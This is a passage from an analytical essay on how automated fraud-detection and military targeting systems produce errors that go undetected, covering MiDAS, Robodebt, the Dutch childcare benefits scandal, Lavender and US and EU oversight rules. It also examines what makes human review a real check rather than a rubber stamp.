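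Asking people to answer before they see a machine's advice takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared this arrangement with showing the advice at the start. Without time pressure, the two gave similar accuracy and similar over-reliance. Under time pressure, showing the advice at the start gave a better balance of accuracy and speed. In sessions that mixed the two arrangements, people under pressure took about 43 seconds when the advice came first and 66 seconds when it came after their first answer.

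An extra 23 seconds on each of 5,000 findings would take about 32 hours of staff time a day, which our fifty reviewers could manage. But forming an independent view of a building takes much longer than answering a question in an experiment, so a reviewer with 7 minutes per finding might have to write down a first answer before she had any evidence for it.

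## Why errors go undetected

If a caseworker accepts a wrong output, someone can still correct the mistake later, but only if they learn about it. Suppose software wrongly reports that Maria Keller was working while she claimed benefits, and the agency demands its money back. The agency is likely to discover its mistake only if it has most of the following:

- a later fact that shows the truth, such as a payroll record with the date she left her job
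- someone with the time and a reason to compare that fact with the finding
- a way for her to complain, which includes a letter that reaches her and explains the accusation
- a record of what the system did, so that staff can trace the cause and find other people with the same problem

Employers close and people throw away payslips, so the records that would expose an error may no longer exist. At Minab, a 2019 note about the site existed but apparently never reached the people choosing targets. A complaint does little to prevent further errors if the official who reads it corrects one file but leaves the faulty rule in place. Without a record of the data and rule behind each finding, nobody can tell whether two complaints have the same cause.

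### How a low recorded error rate can mislead

Suppose an agency accuses 10,000 people of fraud and is wrong about 1,000 of them. It has an old address for 400 of the 1,000, so they never get the letter. Another 300 don't understand the accusation, and 200 no longer have the payslips they need and give up. The remaining 100 appeal, and half of them win. The agency therefore records 50 mistakes in 10,000 accusations, an error rate of 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

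The recorded rate can fall when the agency treats people worse. If it stops answering the phone and only 20 wrongly accused people win, the recorded rate drops to 0.2 percent. The share of appeals that succeed is a better warning. If another 100 people who did commit fraud appeal and all of them lose, a quarter of appeals succeed, and a manager who saw that figure ought to look further. That share isn't an estimate of the true rate either, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

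### Models that learn from their own flags

Someone whose fraud the software missed will not complain, and staff rarely check cases that the software didn't flag. False negatives therefore stay hidden, and they can also skew a model that learns from the agency's past cases.

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 claims of which 50 are fraudulent. Staff have always been more suspicious of North, so they investigate 200 randomly chosen claims there and 100 in South, and find 10 frauds in North and 5 in South. An engineer then trains a model on these records, counting every uninvestigated claim as honest. In the training data, North has twice as much fraud as South, so the model gives claims from North higher fraud scores.

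If the agency now sends all 300 investigations to North, the district with the higher scores, staff will find about 15 frauds there and none in South. The next version of the model will then predict no fraud in South. Each round of new data will match the model's predictions, so the agency may think the model is improving. Only investigating some unflagged claims in South would show that the two districts have the same fraud rate.

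### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on welfare fraud software, Gilman (2026) reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. Unemployment benefit depends on earnings in each week, but MiDAS spread a person's pay for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job, and claimed benefit for the other eight weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would calculate that she had earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, so her honest report of no earnings would look like a lie.

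The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts, and the agency did not email, write or call to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. The agency could then demand up to four times the original benefit, plus interest. Its letters did not explain the factual basis for the fraud finding and often went to the wrong address. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, and the agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered. Gilman takes many of these details from a federal appeals court opinion that drew partly on the claimants' complaint, so some are allegations.

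Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that MiDAS was used to judge cases from as far back as 2007, and that consultants had warned in 2014 that the source documents for older cases were often no longer available.

A regional weekly, Northern Express, described a claimant named Martin whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but the employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS recorded fraud. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

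### Which cases the 93 percent covers

The best-known claim about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong, is based on a 2016 review of only some of its cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed turned out not to be fraud. The system had flagged 53,633 cases in all, so the review covered fewer than half, and these weren't a random sample. They were cases that the computer had decided alone, and reviewers turned to those with some staff involvement afterwards, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

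The full review, which ended in August 2017, covered the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review (2016), computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
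| Full review, staff involved | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, total | 62,784 | 70% |

The total in the last row comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, which counts 43,928 reversals. For MiDAS working alone, 85 percent is therefore a better figure than 93 percent. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but this doesn't prove that they caught the errors, because the cases sent to investigators may have been clearer frauds. Investigators also left almost 10,000 wrong findings in place.

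The 85 percent is the share of fraud findings that were wrong. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to deceive anyone. Someone who made an honest mistake would normally have to repay the benefit, while a fraud finding added a penalty several times as large.

Sources also disagree about who carried out the 2016 review. A federal court credited the state's Auditor General, but FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) and Gilman both attribute it to the unemployment agency itself. If the agency reviewed its own work, it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

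Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7 percent, went through appeals. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have revealed errors in only about 7 percent of all cases, while the review of the cases nobody appealed reversed 70 percent of them.

### How Michigan's errors came out

Legal aid offices noticed the problem soon after the launch, when people accused of fraud flooded them with calls. Administrative law judges saw it too, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to Gilman, the agency had more than enough such cases by 2014 to recognise the failure. Its managers instead complained about the judges. The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after a federal class action, pressure from the federal government and heavy press coverage.

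The agency's accounts gave it little reason to look for errors, because money from wrong accusations looked the same as money from correct ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

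### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a much larger scale in a scheme the public called Robodebt. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with employers' reports to the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights.

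Consider a worker who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and lived on benefit from January to June.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

He correctly declared no income while he was on benefit and owed nothing, but the averaged figures made it look as if he had hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

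Income averaging works only if someone earns the same amount all year, so it fails for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later inquiry points out that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

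The Royal Commission gave the fullest account of Robodebt, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces its overview at length. Before Robodebt, the department had used the same data to pick out about 20,000 files a year. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was designed to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible, and it required recipients to prove the figures wrong.

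Many people couldn't provide old payslips, because the debts went back about five years and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people in the online programme, or 76 percent, had debts that were based on averaging.

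### Why Robodebt lasted four years

The department had evidence of the fault before Robodebt began. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a clear warning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, also advised that year that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

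People could appeal to a tribunal, and many who did won. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* said that the tribunal had rejected income averaging in 424 cases. The government eventually refunded about 381,000 people, roughly 900 for each such ruling.

Even 424 rulings should have been enough to expose the error, because they all concerned the same method. But the department treated each as a problem with one person's debt. It followed the tribunal's instructions for that person and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that if the government had appealed, the cases would have moved to a higher level and become public. The government accepted the losses instead, so lawyers for later claimants could not look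 up the rulings.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The staff had other work, but a few of them could have read the Robodebt decisions and reported what they had in common.

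An outside check made the problem worse. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the information available. Department employees had contributed a good deal to the report, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

Two court cases ended the averaging. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In the second, the Federal Court declared in November 2019 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judgment's observation that the government could have avoided the harm by heeding the tribunal or appealing against its decisions.

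In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, and the law firm in charge expected to begin payments in October, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions, so that a department could not keep losing the same argument in unpublished rulings.

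### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused many thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit. Gilman puts the number at up to 30,000 and reports that many had to repay thousands of euros they didn't have. The software was only one cause of the scandal, though people often describe it as a scandal about an algorithm.

From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the high-scoring ones. The model linked risk with low income and nationality, and Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times more likely to come under suspicion. The scores helped determine which parents the authority checked, but not how much they had to repay.

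The size of the debts resulted from how the authority and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law until 2019. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If she had received €10,000 and lacked a receipt for €200, she might have to repay all €10,000.

Officials made this harsh rule worse. Some families came under suspicion because of the childminding agency they used, whatever their own scores. The authority often did not tell parents which documents were missing, and was slow to answer their objections. A parliamentary inquiry criticised a culture of mistrust based on the assumption that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. Officials also withheld information and misled parliament.

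The law and the officials probably account for most of the financial harm, and the model for part of its unequal distribution. If the authority had picked applications at random, minority parents would have made up a smaller share of those checked, but it would still have ruined families over missing receipts. The debts would have been much smaller if the law had required parents to repay only what they couldn't justify, though the model would still have discriminated.

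Parents could go to court, but for years judges applied the same strict interpretation, so losing an appeal seemed to confirm guilt. The pattern became visible when the lawyer Eva González Pérez took up the cases of many parents who had used the same childminding agency and lost their benefits together. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. The government resigned in January 2021.

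### What fixed rules show about learned models

MiDAS and Robodebt show how false accusations can go undetected when an agency acts on thousands of findings without checking them, requires people to disprove an accusation it hasn't explained, and counts only successful appeals as errors. Both systems relied largely on fixed rules that people had written, and a clerk with a calculator could have repeated Robodebt's averaging, so neither case shows that machine learning makes false accusations. However, an agency could handle a learned model's findings in the same way.

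A learned model's errors may be harder to prove. Averaging was wrong for the same reason in every case, so one court declaration undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. If a model combines fifty features into a score, a claimant who wins her appeal shows only that the model was wrong about her. The agency can truthfully reply that every model makes some mistakes, and nobody can tell from one case whether this model makes too many. But a risk score is openly an estimate, so an agency has less excuse for treating it as proof of a debt.

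### The British model for benefit advances

Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. The advances are loans that cover living costs until the first regular payment. The model refers the riskiest requests to an employee, who approves or rejects them, whereas MiDAS made findings automatically.

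By 2026, members of parliament had learned how much money the Department for Work and Pensions' anti-fraud model for Universal Credit had saved, but not how often it was right. The department's most senior official wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department attributed a much larger reduction in fraud to its other controls, and did not tell Trendall's publication whether the model had saved more than it cost.

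Precision depends on how many requests the model referred in total, which Trendall's account does not include. Staff agreed with 88 percent of the referrals if there were 8,000, but with only 10 percent if there were 70,000, in which case 63,000 people faced an extra check while they were short of money. A spokesperson said that the model was "three times better at identifying fraud risk", without saying what it was compared with. If the comparison is with random checks and one request in a hundred is fraudulent, three in a hundred referrals would be correct.

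The department published a fairness analysis in July 2025, after years of pressure from campaigners. It found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. The model also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones, but staff rejected the same share of referred requests from each group. This could mean that the model was equally precise for both groups, or that staff had the same bias as the model. The analysis concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and the department promised to retrain it.

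Retraining could bring back the problem of North and South. The original model learned from past claims and fraud referrals, according to the public-sector technology news site UKAuthority. If the new version learns mainly from requests that the old one referred, it may miss the same kinds of cases. The published accounts don't show whether the department has guarded against this.

UKAuthority reports that the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, also found only a limited ability to test for unfair effects. Claimants often skip the optional questions about themselves, and the department stored personal data separately for security. Age is still the only legally protected characteristic the department has fully tested for. Amnesty International told the committee that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

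The model's public record has 17 redacted fields because the department believes the details could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to hide which features raise a score, but a much weaker one to hide how many referrals turn out to be wrong, since a fraudster could do little with that number.

### Michigan's new tool for food assistance

Michigan now uses AI in another benefit programme. In March 2026 David Knezek, an official of the state's health department, told state senators that the department had introduced an AI tool that reads food-assistance cases before the state pays benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Previously, staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The tool uses Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies, and the department says its staff remain responsible for every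 decision. Another tool reads scanned documents such as pay stubs, so a misread digit could create a discrepancy that the applicant did not cause.

A new federal law gives the state a strong reason to find payment errors, because states must pay a share of food benefit costs that depends on how often they make them. A wrongful refusal doesn't count as a payment error. Suppose a county would approve 60 ineligible households without the tool. With it, staff refuse 50 of them, along with 50 eligible households that had confusing paperwork. The county's wrong payments fall from 60 to 10, which looks like a success because the figure leaves out the 50 eligible households that lost their benefits.

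Knezek said the tool targets cases likely to contain payment errors and also those "most likely for fraud". MiDAS failed partly because it treated errors and fraud as the same thing. When reporters asked about safeguards, the department described how it protects applicants' data, but the article reports no test of how often the tool's flags are right.

### Strikes with no record of the software

Armed forces may not know which of their mistakes involved software. After the American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, which hit more than 85 targets, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify targets. Central Command found "no indication" of AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in western Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a Central Command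 spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the chief technology officer had described.

If the files don't record which software staff used, investigators would find no sign of AI even if it had played a part. The spokesperson was answering questions about one strike, so the answer doesn't prove that the whole Pentagon lacks such records.

Better casualty investigations alone would not solve the problem. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they cover whether a strike harmed civilians but not the technology behind the choice of target. An investigator could therefore confirm a wrongful death without anyone connecting it to a false detection, and the software could repeat the mistake the next day. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since created a standard label for AI-produced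 intelligence, but the label would help only if it stayed with the finding into the strike file.

### Why few people can complain about a wrong strike

The person best able to say whether a strike was a mistake has often been killed in it. Relatives may not know which country fired the missile, much less what information a database held about the house. Al-Rawi's brother identified his remains at the scene, and the family spent two days gathering them. Almost a year later they received an American letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened, and the brother said the US military had paid them no compensation. The family could not challenge a false detection because they had no way to learn that there might have been one.

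The facts available after the strike are also much less clear than a payroll record. Most sources in Airwars' record of the strike described al-Rawi and another named victim as civilians, but one listed them as militia members. In a December 2024 report, the military admitted two civilian deaths but did not specify whether they happened in Iraq or in Syria on the same day.

Official counts probably miss many of the dead. In the war against Islamic State, Airwars attributed at least 8,198 civilian deaths to the American-led coalition, which admitted 1,437 casualties. The military disputes such counts, but even if half of those deaths were not the coalition's fault, the official figure would still leave out about two-thirds of the rest.

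Different errors come to light in war than in a benefits office. A wrongly accused claimant can complain, while a successful fraudster stays quiet. In war, a missile launcher that the software missed may fire, and the commander will hear about it at once, but a family killed in a wrongly identified house can't tell him about the mistake. If he judges the software by the mistakes he hears about, he will want it to flag more targets, even if it already flags too many homes.

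Minab was an exception because reporters could soon establish from public sources that the building was a school. If the missiles had hit a farmhouse and killed everyone inside, the database might still list it as a military site.

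## When human review is a real check

Few of these errors come to light afterwards, so catching them depends largely on the person who looks at an output before anyone acts on it. Governments often answer doubts about automated analysis by pointing out that a person approves every decision. But a person can approve a decision with a signature or a click without reviewing the output, which means comparing it with evidence and being prepared to reject it. The entry in the file may be identical whether an officer approved a target after an hour of checking or while talking on the phone.

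Public debate often treats approval and review as the same thing. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, is confident that there is a human in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. He is probably right, but that human may only be approving strikes, not reviewing them. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. But his own standard is that commanders keep "appropriate human judgment", and clicking to approve a strike doesn't show that they have done so.

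Suppose software produces 1,000 findings, of which 10 percent are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors leaves 20, or 2 percent of all findings. A reviewer who catches 20 percent leaves 80, or 8 percent. If *e* is the share of findings that are wrong and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, the remaining errors make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all findings. The supplier would have to cut the software's error rate from 10 percent to 2.5 percent for the weaker reviewer to leave only 2 percent.

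### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs time and information from outside the system to check the output against. She also needs the authority to stop the decision and assurance that refusing won't get her into trouble, because otherwise she is unlikely to use that authority. Critics conclude that if she lacks any of these four things, her approval is not a real check.

Witnesses made a similar argument on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and the ethicist Joe Chapa. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their warning that human approval may not be enough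 to keep people in control. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, focused on whether the person approving has the time, information and ability to challenge the output. This was expert opinion, so it helps to test each condition against known cases.

The time a check takes varies widely. The West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds per picture and still resisted most of the wrong advice, because they could see the shape of the wings for themselves. Finding out who uses a building may take an hour with maps and local websites.

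A reviewer does not always need information from outside the system. Some outputs contradict themselves or the records behind them, so she can catch many analysis errors using only the system's own sources. Adding up the supposed values of the Veterans Affairs contracts would have shown an absurd total, and an officer could have compared the report about the Chinese ship with the manifest. She does need an outside source to catch an error in the data.

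The reviewer also needs to know where the data came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, pointed out that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

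A reviewer's authority depends partly on what happens if she does nothing. An overworked reviewer delays a strike that needs her signature but lets through one that goes ahead unless she objects. Michigan's unemployment system put the burden of objecting on claimants by recording fraud when they didn't reply. A reviewer's authority can also be too narrow, as with the Australian tribunal, which could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the department from averaging everyone else's income.

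Extra work can penalize reviewers for rejecting findings, even if no one reprimands them. If accepting a finding takes one click but rejecting it requires a ten-minute explanation, a reviewer who rejects 50 findings has more than eight hours of extra writing. Managers can remove this penalty by asking for the same short explanation for both decisions.

Keating's example of the person people imagine in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computerised warning of an American missile attack was false. He had only minutes, but he had information from outside the satellite system. He expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles the system reported, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He later received a reprimand over his paperwork. People can refuse even when they risk punishment, but an organisation that relies on this kind of courage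 will probably get fewer refusals than it needs.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee a good review, because the reviewer must also be better than the machine at spotting the kind of error in question. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can cause accidents. American F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer sets the plane's angle better than they can. The manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

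Kahn's example works because the computer does one narrow job that the Navy can test repeatedly under known conditions, and the Navy learns at once whether each aircraft has cleared the deck. Nobody can run such tests on a system that selects buildings, since conditions differ in every war and the command may never learn who was inside. The argument for removing the human is therefore strongest for tasks where tests have shown that the machine does better alone.

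### Lavender

The best-known account of approval without review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

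According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that about 90 percent belonged to people with links to Hamas. The army then approved widespread use of the lists. The people wrongly flagged included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name or nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. Most of these errors are common in record matching and link analysis. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

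One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man, because Hamas has no women in its armed wing. A recording of the person's voice was enough to confirm this. Keating sums up the account by calling staff a "rubber stamp", a phrase from the magazine's report.

On this account, the officer had almost no time, but listening longer would not have helped because he could not tell from the voice whether the man was a militant. Suppose one in five people wrongly flagged was a woman. A perfect check of every target's sex would then have caught 20 percent of the errors, lowering the error rate only from 10 percent to 8. If nearly all those wrongly flagged were men, the check would have caught almost no errors.

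He could apparently reject a target, but there was pressure not to. An officer told *The Guardian*, which published the same group's testimony, that superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at staff. Other army policies made each error more deadly, and better review of the names would not have changed them. The officers said the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians, and that it often bombed targets in their family homes.

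The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

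The requirement to examine every target and the officers' account of 20-second checks can both be accurate, because the army described what analysts must do rather than what they did in practice. The army's denial that it uses software to identify militants is harder to reconcile with a 2023 talk reported by *The Guardian*. In it, a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their similarity to known Hamas members. He said the unit had used it in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. His account makes the general description of Lavender more credible, but it doesn't confirm how often Lavender was wrong or how long anyone spent on a target.

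Little else seems to have been established in public. Keating, writing in October 2026, still relied on the magazine for the error rate. The most useful evidence would be the army's logs. If they recorded when an analyst opened each file, what he looked at and when he approved the strike, investigators could see whether 20 seconds was typical or only one officer's habit.

### The gap in American policy

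The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that new systems go through reviews to ensure this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. In their view, policymakers wrongly assumed that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the final choice.

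They appear to be right about the gap, but the law of war still applies to a strike planned with a decision-support system, and commanders remain responsible for it. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* notes that commanders and operators should generally verify AI-generated targets independently. But no dedicated rule requires anyone to show, before such software goes into use, that its users can do so.

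The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would fill part of the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planning traditionally involved many specialists who acted as checks on one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

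Legislation would also be harder to undo than Pentagon directives. An expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can waive, reinterpret or quietly revise those directives without congressional approval.

The Pentagon will probably revise the directive anyway, though it may not tighten the rules. In May 2026 Emil Michael said the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave autonomous mine-hunting and missile interceptors in space as examples, but not software that recommends targets. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, and no new version appears to be public.

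NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of an unpublished revision to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision describes the present arrangement as one in which "a human initiates actions" and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". At present nothing happens if the person does nothing, but in such systems an action could go ahead unless the person stops it, so a tired or distracted reviewer would be much more dangerous.

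The same document warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but it doesn't include the ethical guidelines it calls necessary. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. Being named gives that person a strong reason to refuse a doubtful target, provided they have the power to do so. But ordering reviewers to be careful doesn't give them the time they need. A limit on how many targets one reviewer may approve in a shift would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could count the approvals.

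### Too few people to apply the guidelines

The Pentagon has six general guidelines, the "responsible AI" tenets it set out in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz directed a Government Accountability Office review of them, published on 14 October 2026. She told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, but that the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow it.

The division that helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter specifying how often it should meet.

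The division's staff advise the people who build and use the systems. They don't review individual targets, so filling the empty posts would not directly catch a wrong target. With more than 300 AI projects in the department, three people have over 100 projects each, and even ten would have more than 30.

The reviewers also surveyed officials from ten projects, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (NPR, published by KJZZ, 2026) gives some of their answers. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 300 is too few to estimate how common these problems are. But an agency that doesn't monitor a system in use can't know whether the people reviewing the system's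 output are catching errors.

The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to write a charter for the council. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. The staffing commitment is in doubt because officials told the Accountability Office they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

### European rules on oversight and scores

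The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about over-trust. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

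These articles cover authority well, but they set no minimum time for a review and do not generally require evidence from outside the system. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since the cadets' knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is a much more concrete protection if the second person does not simply read what the first one wrote.

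The Act would not have applied to Minab or Lavender even if European forces had been involved, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Civil agencies also have more time to comply with the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

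A European court ruling addresses who really makes a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and how such scores generally work, but not the weights behind it. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they seriously affect someone, so SCHUFA argued that its score was only preparation for a decision the bank had made.

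The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the bank's final approval counted as the decision, the woman could not challenge the calculation that had determined the outcome, because the bank didn't have it.

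Under the ruling, national law, a contract or the person's consent can still permit such scores, with safeguards such as the right to contest the result. The ruling doesn't cover military targeting. Its reasoning is still useful for civil agencies, because the test is how much the official relied on the score rather than whether she signed the form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the underlying article, partly to make automated decisions easier to use in contracts.

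### A second source and a warning that blocks

A second source of data can reduce both the number of errors and the amount of checking. Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings labeled as military includes 100 that are wrongly listed. If a map of schools, clinics and businesses contradicts 80 of the wrong entries and 45 of the 900 correct ones, analysts have to check 125 conflicts instead of all 1,000 buildings. If they resolve every conflict correctly, the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. At 36 minutes per conflict, the checking takes 75 hours.

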